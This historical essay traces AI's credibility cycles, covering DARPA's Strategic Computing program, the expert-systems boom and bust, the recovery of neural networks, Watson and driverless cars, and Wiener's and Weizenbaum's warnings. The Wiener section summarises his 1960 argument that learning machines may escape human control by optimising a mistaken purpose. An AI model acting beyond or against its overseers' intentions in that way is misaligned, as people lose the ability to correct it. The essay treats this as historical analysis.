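According to Haigh, politicians in Britain and the rest of Europe took advantage of a widespread belief that leadership in computing would soon matter more to a country than traditional manufacturing. Garvey thinks the size of DARPA's program inspired ESPRIT, but this is doubtful because DARPA finished its plan on October 28, 1983, and *IEEE Spectrum* was already covering ESPRIT in its November issue. The Alvey committee recommended Britain's program in 1982. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book came too late to have started either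 Alvey or MCC.

### How DARPA sold Strategic Computing

DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of its program, then stopped paying for it before they finished. They got more and better documents from former employees' garages, attics and basements than from the agency.

They trace the program to Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. In the fall of 1981, Kahn suggested a large increase in research to the agency's director, Robert Cooper. He believed that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for major advances, and that tight budgets in the 1970s had left university researchers with too little to do. His first written proposal, in September 1982, asked for $648–730 million over six years. He justified the request by citing competition with Japan, which had already overtaken the United States in memory chips. He called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer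 field".

Kahn's next draft, of May 1983, replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the rival but kept the same main areas of research. DARPA's published plan, *Strategic computing*, justified the program by citing "critical problems in defense" and recent technical advances. Since Kahn could change the rival without changing the research, fear of Japan probably helped sell the program more than it shaped the program's design.

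Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind the United States and heading in the wrong direction. Yet "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", Cooper later recalled, and he used the argument "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress. He said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for it.

Congress was easily persuaded to fund the program. Feigenbaum told a House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable". In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper had requested $50 million for the program's first year, and Battista recommended spending substantially more. On December 8, 1983, President Reagan signed the budget that included the program.

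Cooper's admission is unusually good evidence that a public story helped win money for AI research, because he was the official who used the story. The book's role is less certain. Feigenbaum said in a later interview that it had "a huge influence" on the program by winning over congressional staff, but he was not a neutral judge. Battista made his complaint so early in 1983 that he may not have read the book. His comparison was with the car industry, whose troubles were well known in Congress.

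Fear of Japan also led the government to fund projects unrelated to thinking machines. In 1979 the Defense Department started a $320.5 million program to improve military chips, which had fallen behind commercial ones as Japanese competition drove the industry forward. Overall defense spending was also rising quickly under Reagan. DARPA might well have received more money for computing without any publicity about AI, but the Fifth Generation project made AI an obvious place to spend it.

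### The autonomous land vehicle

Cooper thought that Congress would not pay for research without knowing what the military would get. Kahn objected that nobody could name the results in advance. He compared it to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find. While Kahn was in the hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had recently joined the agency, rewrite the plan around military applications. These were an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, a battle management system for the Navy and an autonomous land vehicle for the Army.

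The vehicle was supposed to travel 50 kilometers cross-country at up to 60 kilometers per hour, inspect a target and report back. DARPA estimated that this would require an expert system that applied 7,000 rules per second, but existing systems applied 50 to 100.

Clint Kelly, who ran the vehicle program, asked computer vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable. He found their answers too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent to them". When they objected, he compromised, but they still thought the schedule was too hard. DARPA then turned the schedule into a series of public demonstrations and gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle. The schedule had become a requirement before most of the university researchers who were supposed to supply the vision software had signed their contracts.

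DARPA soon added a demonstration for May 1985, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. The vehicle, an eight-wheeled box the size of a small truck, covered 1,016 meters of paved road in 1,060 seconds. That is slower than a person walks, but DARPA said it was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. The rules allowed the vehicle to travel up to a quarter of the distance without using its vision system.

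Martin Marietta's engineers found that getting software to detect a road was much harder than they had expected. Mud from other vehicles hid the edge of the pavement. In the fall, the lower sun produced glare from pebbles in the road surface, which caused the software to make errors. Programs that worked on flat ground failed on hills, and one that worked on hills failed on curves. Because another demonstration was always approaching, the engineers concentrated on passing it. One contractor's software for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a parking lot.

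Kelly issued news releases and invited reporters to watch the vehicle. According to Roland and Shiman, this visibility made failure unacceptable and encouraged Martin Marietta to choose safe technology. Chuck Thorpe, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, feared that the program's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos". Publicity therefore affected what the engineers worked on, but the demonstrations were also for Congress and the armed services, so the effect of the press is hard to isolate.

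Carnegie Mellon built its own vehicle for experiments, a converted Chevrolet van called Navlab. It attracted less attention than Martin Marietta's demonstrations, and its failures mattered less. In early tests it moved at ten centimeters per second, which gave researchers time to try methods too slow for those demonstrations.

### How an expert system reasons

While DARPA was planning its vehicle, companies were buying expert systems for ordinary business. An expert system keeps its knowledge in a set of rules, and a separate program called an inference engine applies them. The rules below are invented, but they concern the kind of problem that the best-known commercial system, XCON, solved for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which assembled computers to suit each customer:

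1. If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a disk controller.
2. If the order includes a disk controller, the main cabinet is full and there is no second cabinet, add a second cabinet.
3. If the order includes a second cabinet but only one power supply, add another power supply.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive for a computer with a full cabinet and one power supply. The first rule adds a controller. The order now meets the conditions of the second rule, which adds a cabinet, and the third rule then adds a power supply. No other rule applies, so the engine stops. This is called forward chaining because the engine works from known facts to conclusions. In backward chaining, the engine starts with a possible conclusion, such as the need for another power supply, and looks for a rule that would lead to it. It then checks that rule's conditions, using other rules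 where necessary, until it reaches facts it can look up or ask the user about.

If DEC introduces a disk drive with a built-in controller, the first rule still adds a separate controller, and the other two then add a cabinet and a power supply the customer doesn't need. The program can't detect the mistake, because it has no information about disk drives beyond its rules. Engineers call such a system brittle, meaning it works well on the cases its rules cover and may fail badly just outside them. Someone has to correct the first rule and then check that the change hasn't broken any others.

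### XCON and the commercial boom

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon delivered the first version of XCON, with about 480 rules, to DEC in 1980. Haigh reports in *Communications of the ACM* that DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. *Someone Said This Would Happen*, an unsigned history from A History of AI, puts XCON's savings at $25 million but gives no source. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

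If DEC's claims were roughly right, XCON was a good investment for a company that sold complicated computers in large numbers, although people often cite its 59 staff as proof that expert systems cost too much. Even if each of them cost DEC $200,000 a year, the total would be $11.8 million, less than half of the lower savings figure. A company that could save only $2 million a year would have lost money with a team a quarter of that size.

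Haigh found that almost every textbook or magazine discussion of expert systems mentioned XCON. In September 1983 the CBS Evening News reported that another system, PROSPECTOR, which contained the knowledge of nine geologists, had helped a company find deposits of the metal molybdenum in Washington State. According to typical estimates cited by Senator, investment in expert systems reached about $1 billion in 1985 alone. Peter Hart, who had helped create PROSPECTOR's research program and then started a company, remembered that a new firm seemed to form every week.

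Feigenbaum helped found several of these firms. Two of them, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, won Strategic Computing contracts to build general-purpose "shells", expert systems without rules, to which customers could add their own. He therefore stood to gain from the program his warnings about Japan had helped sell. His warnings may still have been sincere, as he had believed in expert systems since the 1960s.

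### The "Dark Ages" panel of 1984

At the height of this excitement, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI" at its 1984 conference in Austin, Texas. Drew McDermott described there how an AI winter might arrive within five years. In his scenario, Strategic Computing would collapse "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll", the Fifth Generation project would come to nothing, and the Japanese government would immediately leave computing. Startups, corporate interest and research money would all disappear. He called this a worst case and thought even a milder version unlikely.

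Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI research at DARPA, expected some companies to fail but thought government funding would continue and probably grow. He had previously worked for the Navy, where practically every computer project he looked at had run into trouble, but enough projects succeeded that the Navy kept buying computers. Another panelist, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University, predicted an "AI dusk" instead of a winter. He hoped AI companies would return to solid research, as many biotechnology companies had after making incredible claims.

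An audience member asked which expert systems were in successful use, apart from XCON, which was "fast becoming ancient history". John McDermott named several but admitted that he did not know how companies were using the ones he had not worked on. According to McDermott and colleagues, Schank warned that many large companies had staffed their AI groups with people from other fields who had read a book about AI. Large investments seem to have been made without enough evidence to support them, and some of the people best placed to know said so in public.

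### What happened from 1987

DARPA abandoned the autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. By then the vehicle had a new engine and better computers, and was finally receiving software from the universities. The general-purpose shells also disappointed DARPA because they never became usable in the military projects. But the program's speech recognition research met its targets, and Navlab provided an important foundation for later self-driving cars. DARPA gradually stopped talking about machine intelligence and moved its computing research toward very fast machines for scientific calculation.

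The commercial market also shrank. Companies that sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations built for the programming language most AI researchers used, lost their customers to cheaper general-purpose computers. Symbolics, one of the best known, went bankrupt. Mentions of expert systems in books peaked in the late 1980s and then fell even faster than mentions of AI.

The collapse was slower and less complete than the worst case Drew McDermott had described, though Haigh writes that the disaster took place "just as described." Federal spending on AI was more than twice as high in 1988 as in 1984. Japan's project ran for its planned ten years, though it produced no new industry. The four best-known expert system companies survived for at least another decade, according to Senator. Carnegie Group was bought in 1998 and Inference Corporation in 1999, Teknowledge closed between 2007 and 2010,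 and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. Parts of McDermott's scenario did come true, since large companies lost interest and researchers stopped using the name AI.

### Why the boom ended

Expert systems were brittle, could not learn and dealt poorly with uncertain information. They also tended to solve only a small part of a professional's problem. Senator, who compares this boom with the current one in language models, gives the example of a program that diagnoses illnesses perfectly but saves doctors little time, because diagnosis is a small part of their work.

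These limits help explain why the shells sold badly. A shell came without knowledge, and collecting the knowledge was the expensive part. The early medical program Mycin had taken about twenty person-years for just 475 rules, or roughly two weeks per rule. Customers wanted finished products for their own industries.

Expert systems were also expensive to maintain. Companies bought them to save on scarce experts, but then had to hire AI specialists to maintain them, whose wages had risen because of a shortage. These costs were largely due to the systems' brittleness, since a system that could adapt to new products would have needed fewer people to rewrite its rules.

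Cheaper workstations from companies such as Sun explain the fall of the Lisp machine makers, but not why demand for expert systems fell. If anything, cheaper hardware should have increased demand. IntelliCorp adapted its software to run on personal computers and still did not attract many customers.

Budget politics affected DARPA more than the companies. In 1985 Congress passed a deficit reduction law that essentially stopped the growth in defense spending. The resulting shortage disrupted Strategic Computing and led DARPA in 1986 to cancel the other vehicles Carnegie Mellon had planned to build. DARPA's computing office also got a new director, Jack Schwartz, in November 1987, just before the agency dropped the land vehicle. A missed promise may have made the vehicle easy to cut, but the agency had to save money regardless.

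The publicity probably did the most harm by attracting customers who were then disappointed. Many of the magazine readers who learned that XCON saved DEC millions of dollars ran companies that could not save nearly as much. When their own systems failed to recover their cost, they had reason to distrust the next AI product. This explanation fits the evidence, but it would be stronger with records from companies that bought a system because of such an article and later gave it up.

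Haigh's comparison with relational databases helps to test these explanations. A relational database stores information in linked tables, so that a company can list every customer who bought a product. Like expert systems, relational databases began as a bold idea that many people thought impractical. In both cases, researchers built impressive prototypes, and startups with close ties to universities sold the software. Yet the database companies prospered, and one of them, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses, so a new technology with ambitious claims and university startups was not bound to collapse.

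Haigh attributes the difference between expert systems and databases to skills, because most companies struggled to develop the expertise that expert systems required. Databases also needed trained staff, but the same software could store a bank's accounts or a factory's parts without months of interviews with experts. Oracle later added rule-based processing to its databases, so some of the technology survived as part of a more useful product. The comparison doesn't rule out publicity as a cause, because newspapers had predicted for forty years that machines would soon think but had made no such claim about databases.

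In South Korea, AI publications and funding kept rising in these years, even though expert systems were no less brittle there. Korean funders may have had other goals, or may have invested too little in expert systems to be disappointed. In either case, the software's weaknesses alone do not explain the American cuts, which also depended on what American customers and officials had expected and how much money they had left to spend.

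## How AI lost credibility and regained it

A research field can lose credibility with one group of people and keep it with another. Scientists want to know whether a result is correct and new. Funders want work they can defend to their superiors, and customers want products that save more than they cost. The public can believe in thinking machines without checking results or buying products. In the 1990s, after the expert systems market collapsed, companies and funders were much less interested in AI, but universities still taught it and millions of people followed Deep Blue's match against Kasparov.

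### Two early critics

Mortimer Taube was a librarian with a doctorate in philosophy who developed an early method of finding documents by combining subject terms. In 1961 he published *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines*. *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI* (Bardi, 2024) quotes him as writing that "science becomes indistinguishable from superstition" when reputable scientists accept explanations merely because they could be true. One of his main targets was Simon and Newell's General Problem Solver, a program that compared its current state with its goal and looked for a step to reduce the difference. It could solve puzzles, but Taube thought it had little in common with how people solve problems in ordinary life. He also worried that speculative research would take public money from more pressing needs.

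Taube expected scientists to attack critics like him or, worse, to ignore them. His book is now mostly forgotten, as Garvey (2021) notes in *New Article on History of AI Criticism*, even though Taube worked in information processing himself. The book did not deter ARPA, the field's largest funder, which opened its computing office the year after it was published.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was harder to ignore. His brother worked at RAND, where Simon and Newell had developed their programs, and RAND hired Dreyfus as a consultant. His *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) compared Simon's 1957 forecasts with the results so far. In 1958 Simon, Newell and their colleague J. C. Shaw described a chess program they had not finished debugging, yet they cited their experience with chess to support further predictions. The next year another philosopher wrote that machines were "already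 capable of a good game", but in October 1960 the program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

Dreyfus blamed the press and some AI researchers for such false impressions, but many of his examples came from other scholars. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, praised a computer's proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. He thought the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years. Dreyfus pointed out that the proof was usually credited to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

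Dreyfus also argued that the disappointments had a common cause, which was that digital computers process separate, definite items one step at a time. He thought they therefore could not notice a promising part of a chessboard without checking every move, as a good player does. Nor could they tell what matters in a problem or cope with ambiguous sentences, as people can. He compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and believes he is getting closer to the moon. He expected computers to do well at tasks with simple, fixed rules, such as logic and checkers, and badly at translation or recognizing varied patterns.

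Seymour Papert of MIT replied in a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He defended Simon's honesty and accused Dreyfus of treating the problems of particular programs as obstacles for all programs. He also objected that Dreyfus had judged all digital computers by the small machines of the 1950s, without asking what a computer with a million times the capacity might do. Papert denied that the field had stagnated and noted that a chess program had since beaten Dreyfus.

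Dreyfus was right to doubt the forecasts, because no computer was world chess champion by November 1967. But digital computers now translate and recognize faces, which Dreyfus had thought would require an entirely different kind of machine, so Papert was right about their capacity. These systems learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules for each case, so Dreyfus's doubts about rules have held up better than his doubts about computers.

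Papert also wrote that questions about the honesty and reliability of AI researchers hung over many discussions at the time. Some people told him not to bother defending Simon, since others really had made false claims. ARPA kept funding Papert's laboratory, so doubts among academics did not necessarily end a laboratory's funding.

### McDermott's test for program names

Criticism from inside the field was more practical. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) wrote in the SIGART newsletter that AI had "always been on the border of respectability". He blamed part of the problem on *wishful mnemonics*, names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. A programmer might call the main part of a program UNDERSTAND, but the program would run the same way if it were called G0034. McDermott recommended using the name G0034 and then trying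 to convince someone that G0034 understood anything.

McDermott applied the same test to the General Problem Solver, which Taube had attacked fifteen years earlier. He thought its name had caused needless excitement and suggested "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. He also criticized researchers for writing about improved versions of programs that they had never finished.

McDermott was less hostile than Taube or Dreyfus and thought most AI researchers were responsible people, though he joked that saying anything good about anyone was beyond the scope of his paper. He advised his colleagues to give their programs plain technical names, which they could do without giving up their research. But this was hard to do when writing to funders, who were unlikely to pay for a "local feature-guided network searcher".

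### Work under other names

In 1984 McDermott described a future in which researchers would hurriedly rename their projects, and after 1987 many did. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, companies had already promoted "expert systems" as a less controversial label than "artificial intelligence". In the 1990s they sold much the same rule-based software as "business logic", and researchers could also call it "knowledge-based systems". Other work continued under the names machine learning, pattern recognition or data mining (the search for useful patterns in large databases).

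The term "artificial intelligence" had lost standing by 2010. Books mentioned it less than a third as often as at its peak in the 1980s, and the rate was still falling. AI researchers had dominated the first ten years of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, but no one won it for work in AI between 1995 and 2010.

Neither measure shows how much research was going on. Book mentions fall whether researchers stop working or just change their vocabulary. Turing Awards usually honor work that is many years old, so the gap may partly reflect what the committees thought of AI in the 1970s and 1980s. Judea Pearl, whose 2011 award ended the gap, had published his most important book on the subject in 1988.

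In 1991 the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that nobody talked about reproducing the full range of human intelligence any more, and he described "a retreat into specialized subproblems". In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to help choose its papers and found that few were interested. Haigh attributes their distance from the AI community partly to the stigma of the AI winter and partly to the dominance of symbolic AI in the field's older organizations.

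Some of these researchers had never called their work AI, so they were not renaming it. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, whom Haigh cites, found that pattern recognition had been a largely separate research community since the 1950s, often based in engineering schools. This weakens the claim in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI* (Ballatore and Natale, 2023) that for about a decade after the funding cuts of the mid-1970s, researchers called their work machine learning or pattern recognition to avoid the term "AI". Some may have done so, but SIGART's membership was growing rapidly in those years, which suggests that the name still attracted people.

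### Did only the name change?

A new name does not by itself change how people work. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes Philip Agre's observation that researchers who apply a new method to a real problem usually have to combine it with existing methods, which may pull it back toward the old approach. Business logic was mostly a new label, but the methods used in language and speech research changed a great deal.

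Symbolic AI researchers had assumed that a computer needed knowledge of the world to handle language. One of their examples was "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". A reader knows that "flies" is a verb in the first sentence and part of a noun in the second because fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Efforts to write down all such knowledge failed. Frederick Jelinek, who joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist, led a speech group at IBM that instead counted which words tended to follow which.

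Suppose a recording contains the word "bought" followed by a sound that could be "two" or "too". In an invented collection of text, "bought" appears 1,000 times, followed by "two" 30 times and by "too" twice, so the estimated probabilities are 0.03 and 0.002. If the sound fits both words equally well, the program chooses "two" because it is 15 times as likely, without having been given any rule about grammar or what people buy.

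This method needs a great deal of text, which was hard to find in electronic form in the 1970s. IBM got much of its text from about 100 million words of legal documents it had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. It would have made a poor demonstration for reporters, unlike the Georgetown translation system, which was much less capable but printed its answers within seconds. By about 1992, statistical methods had become standard in language research, and cheaper computers soon made them practical.

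Standards of proof changed too. Researchers increasingly trained a program on one part of their data and measured its errors on the rest. In the late 1980s, DARPA began to compare speech systems on shared test recordings. A team that doesn't know the test sentences can't build a dictionary around them, the way the Georgetown team could when it chose its own. Such a test also largely answers McDermott's objection, because a program gets the same score whether its author calls it UNDERSTAND or G0034.

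The tests can also have misleading names, however. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) argued that researchers name tests after broad abilities, such as reading comprehension, when the tests measure only narrow versions of them. A reader who sees that a program beat people at "reading comprehension" may conclude far more than the score supports. People could still exaggerate the importance of a task even after shared tests had made it harder to exaggerate a program's performance on it.

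### How neural networks recovered

Neural networks also needed a new training method. Researchers in the 1960s could not train networks with several layers because they did not know what each hidden unit should have done. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published in 1986, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's final error. It requires each unit's output to change smoothly instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a threshold.

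Take a weight w that feeds a hidden unit with output h, which in turn affects the network's output o. If E is the error, then:

∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂o × ∂o/∂h × ∂h/∂w

Each term on the right shows how much one quantity changes when the next one changes slightly. If the three terms are 0.5, −2 and 0.1, their product is −0.1, so raising the weight slightly would reduce the error. With a step size of 1, the program raises the weight by 0.1. It does the same for every other weight, adding up the effects where a weight influences the output by several routes, then moves on to more examples. Unlike Rosenblatt's rule for a single layer, this procedure is not guaranteed to find the best weights, but it often finds good ones.

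Researchers at Bell Laboratories trained neural networks on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 the company NCR put the technology into machines that read checks, an early commercial success. But neural networks remained a minority interest until about 2010. In 2009 Hinton and two of his students started a summer project at Microsoft. Within months their network matched a speech transcription system that the company had been developing for more than ten years. Another of his students took the approach to Google, which soon used it in Android phones.

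In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, in which programs identify the objects in photographs. Programs could make five guesses for each picture. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. AlexNet ran on graphics processors, chips made for video games that could do many calculations at once cheaply.

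These results restored the credibility of neural networks with other researchers and with technology companies. Microsoft and Google could compare the networks with their own products, so they didn't have to rely on newspapers or on Hinton's promises. Haigh's account suggests that the technology recovered before the name "artificial intelligence" did. At the time people usually called the work machine learning or deep learning, and the older name came back into general use for it later in the decade, as investment grew.

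### Watson in medicine

IBM had started using the name AI again a little earlier, to promote its question-answering system, Watson. Watson became famous in 2011 when it won on *Jeopardy!* It searched millions of documents for phrases statistically similar to the question. IBM soon announced that it would apply the technology to medicine.

Quiz questions have known answers, usually somewhere in print, whereas a cancer patient's records may be incomplete or contradictory, and doctors may disagree about the best treatment. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on a Watson system to advise cancer doctors, then shelved it in 2016 before it had entered regular use. The University of Texas auditors who reported this examined the spending and contracts, not the quality of the software. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and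 incorrect" treatment recommendations from another product, Watson for Oncology. Doctors had trained it mostly on invented cases instead of real patients' records. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business.

Watson's failure damaged IBM's reputation in medicine but did not stop the growth of AI. In the 1980s, almost every article about expert systems had cited the same success, XCON, so companies whose own systems disappointed them had few other reasons to keep believing in the technology. By 2018, however, hundreds of millions of people used neural networks whenever they dictated a message or searched their photographs. Watson's medical products also used different methods from many of these systems, so specialists had little reason to treat Watson's failure as evidence against neural networks.

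### Driverless cars

Forecasts about driverless cars were at least as bold. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for commercial ride services by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. All three forecasts failed. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in 2024.

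But Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded to other cities. In 2024 it recalled its software after one of its cars hit a telephone pole in Phoenix, but by 2025 it was giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week.

The forecasts were still hype, and they cost some companies billions of dollars. But Google's parent company could afford to keep funding Waymo long after Brin's date had passed. DARPA's land vehicle lacked that protection in 1987, when the agency needed to save money. A rich and patient owner probably helped driverless cars more than any improvement in their public reputation did.

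### Does failure keep the idea alive?

Ballatore and Natale offer another explanation for AI's survival. They apply their earlier argument to the field's failures as well, saying that disputes between believers and skeptics keep the thinking machine in public view. In their view, nobody can settle whether such a machine is possible, so each failure reopens the question. In 2022, for example, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Google rejected the claim, and the dispute brought the question back into the news.

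The 1990s are a good test of this theory because they followed a large and public failure. If failure sustained interest, people should have kept writing about AI. Instead, its share of book mentions fell for two decades. Sue Curry Jansen even put the field in the past tense in a 2002 chapter, *What Was Artificial Intelligence?*

Ballatore and Natale could reply that they are explaining how the idea survived, not how popular it was. Some evidence supports this. In March 2005, newspapers across the United States reported that Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot handheld computer, had founded a company to build human-level AI. The computer scientist Peter Kassan responded with a long skeptical article in *Skeptic* magazine. This is the kind of exchange Ballatore and Natale describe, but Kassan attributed the wide coverage to Hawkins's fame as an inventor, not to any continuing controversy.

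The theory also does not easily explain why other ambitious fields faded. In the early 1990s, researchers in artificial life made bold claims about programs that copied themselves and evolved. The field later broke up, as cybernetics had decades before. If disappointment and argument were enough to sustain an idea, both fields should have lasted longer.

AI had a more secure place in universities. In 1991, as companies were losing interest, the Association for Computing Machinery's model curriculum listed AI and robotics among ten subjects that all computer science students should study. Students therefore kept learning about AI whether or not newspapers were arguing about it. Controversy may have helped keep the thinking machine in the public imagination, but funding returned after researchers, many of whom avoided the name AI, had produced systems that worked.

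## How public stories shaped which risks were taken seriously

A forecast that machines will soon match people can be read as a promise or a warning, since both assume that capable machines are near. In the late 1950s, IBM's checkers program learned to beat its programmer. Many people saw this as progress, but Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, saw it as evidence that a machine could escape its maker's control. *Life*'s 1970 forecast of a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years could also easily be read either way.

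The risk that alarmed people most changed over time. Stories of the 1950s and 1960s were mainly about lost jobs, those of the 1980s about nuclear war, and those since 2014 increasingly about machines that people can't control. Policies and research programs followed some of these fears, but several had begun before the best-known warnings.

### Wiener's warnings

Wiener deliberately sought publicity for the dangers of the new machines. In his 1956 autobiography, which IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes, he recalled deciding to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity". In August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, that a cheap computer connected to sensors and motors would lead to "the factory without employees" (Wiener, 1949, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). He guessed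 that this would cause a crisis in ten to twenty years, or mass unemployment within two years if a war forced companies to replace conscripted workers quickly. He had refused to advise a large company on such machines. He suggested that the union could develop them itself and keep the profits for labor, or try to suppress the idea.

The press did not always publish Wiener's warning. The *New York Times* commissioned an essay from him in 1949 and asked for rewrites, but printed none of it until decades later, when it ran a long excerpt, according to Gizmodo's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In*. But by about 1950 business managers were inviting him to speak. TIME's *Come the Revolution* describes a dinner at which Luther Gulick, an expert on public administration, estimated that intelligent machines would replace 7.5 million workers in ten years. An executive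 from Remington Rand told the same audience that the company's UNIVAC computer could work out a payroll for 10,000 employees in 40 minutes. The executive had a commercial interest in the machine that worried Gulick, and he assured the diners that people always adopt new tools gradually.

*Collier's* asked "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?", and *Fortune* thought one probably could replace office workers. Ensmenger (2010) sees IBM's help with the film *Desk Set* as part of the company's effort to calm fears of such replacement. Wiener approached the unions, but this produced no coordinated plan, according to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*.

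In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that people could lose control of machines that learn. A checkers program that learns reviews past games and changes how much weight it gives to each feature of the board. Its programmer can no longer predict its strategy, and it may act faster than anyone can understand, so people may discover a mistake too late to stop it. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that controls nuclear weapons would have to learn from war games, and if the rules of the game differ from what people want for their country, it might win under those rules and destroy the country. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one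 they really desire.

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960 that a machine has no will of its own and can only carry out human intentions. This missed part of Wiener's point, because the bottle factory in his article also has no will. Much later, the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* noted how closely the article anticipated current arguments about AI risk. But no substantial research program on the problem followed in Wiener's time, even though he was famous and had published in a leading journal.

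### The automation debate and the 1964 commission

Lost jobs received more official attention. On March 22, 1964, a group of activists, economists and scientists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. Its signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) was most concerned with "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. It expected such machines to produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labor. As evidence, it cited output per hour of work, which had risen by more than 3.5 percent a year since 1960, while unemployment had stayed at 5.5 percent or more. The committee argued that displaced workers would be unable to buy the goods, since most people get their income from a job, so it wanted the government to guarantee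 everyone an adequate income, whether or not they worked.

The White House replied two weeks later that Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on the subject. The U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), a record of hearings on the proposal, shows that Senator Jacob Javits and others had introduced a first version on July 25, 1963, citing displaced workers and the level of unemployment. That was eight months before the memorandum, so the memorandum could not have caused the commission. Earlier articles about automation may have made senators more interested, but the senators also had the unemployment figures.

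The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. Its members included Reuther and IBM's chairman, Thomas Watson Jr., who dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because IBM sold them. The report rejected the idea that the country would soon produce so much that jobs would become obsolete. If computers had transformed the economy, output per hour should have jumped. It had grown by 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by about 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965, which the commission called an acceleration but not a "sharp break".

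The commission blamed unemployment on weak demand. Unemployment falls only if output grows faster than the combined growth of productivity and the labor force, minus any decline in working hours. If productivity rises by 2.8 percent a year, the labor force grows by 1.5 percent, and hours fall by 0.3 percent, all close to the commission's figures for the period, output must grow by about 4 percent a year to keep unemployment steady. From 1953 to 1960 it grew by 2.4 percent a year, and unemployment rose. After 1960 it grew by slightly more than 4.5 percent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 percent to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965, even though companies were installing more computers than ever.

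This was a strong answer to the memorandum's claim about its own decade, but it could not settle what computers would do later. The commission still partly agreed with the memorandum's remedy. It recommended government jobs for people who could not find work and an income floor for poor families, but Congress enacted neither. Reuther and four colleagues complained that the report lacked urgency.

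The debate also led IBM, which had an interest in the results, to give Harvard $5 million for a ten-year program on technology and society, as Hertzberg reported in *IBM Gives Harvard $5 Million Grant For Study of Effects of Automation*. Harvard had first turned down a narrower IBM grant to study automation and employment, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Technology Makes Us 'Individuals'*. Four years into the program, its researchers concluded that technology had given most Americans more personal choice than ever. The director said IBM had not interfered. None of this seems to have slowed AI, since ARPA was starting its large grants to MIT in the same years.

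### Weizenbaum's objections

At MIT in the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was shocked that users confided in it and that some of his colleagues predicted cheap automated therapy. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* credits these reactions with making him a skeptic. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers "tasks that demand wisdom". His warning did not depend on capable machines being near. He set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become, but he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns because it would not have grown up as a person does.

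According to lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, he also opposed work on speech recognition because it was expensive, the Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and governments might use it to monitor telephone calls.

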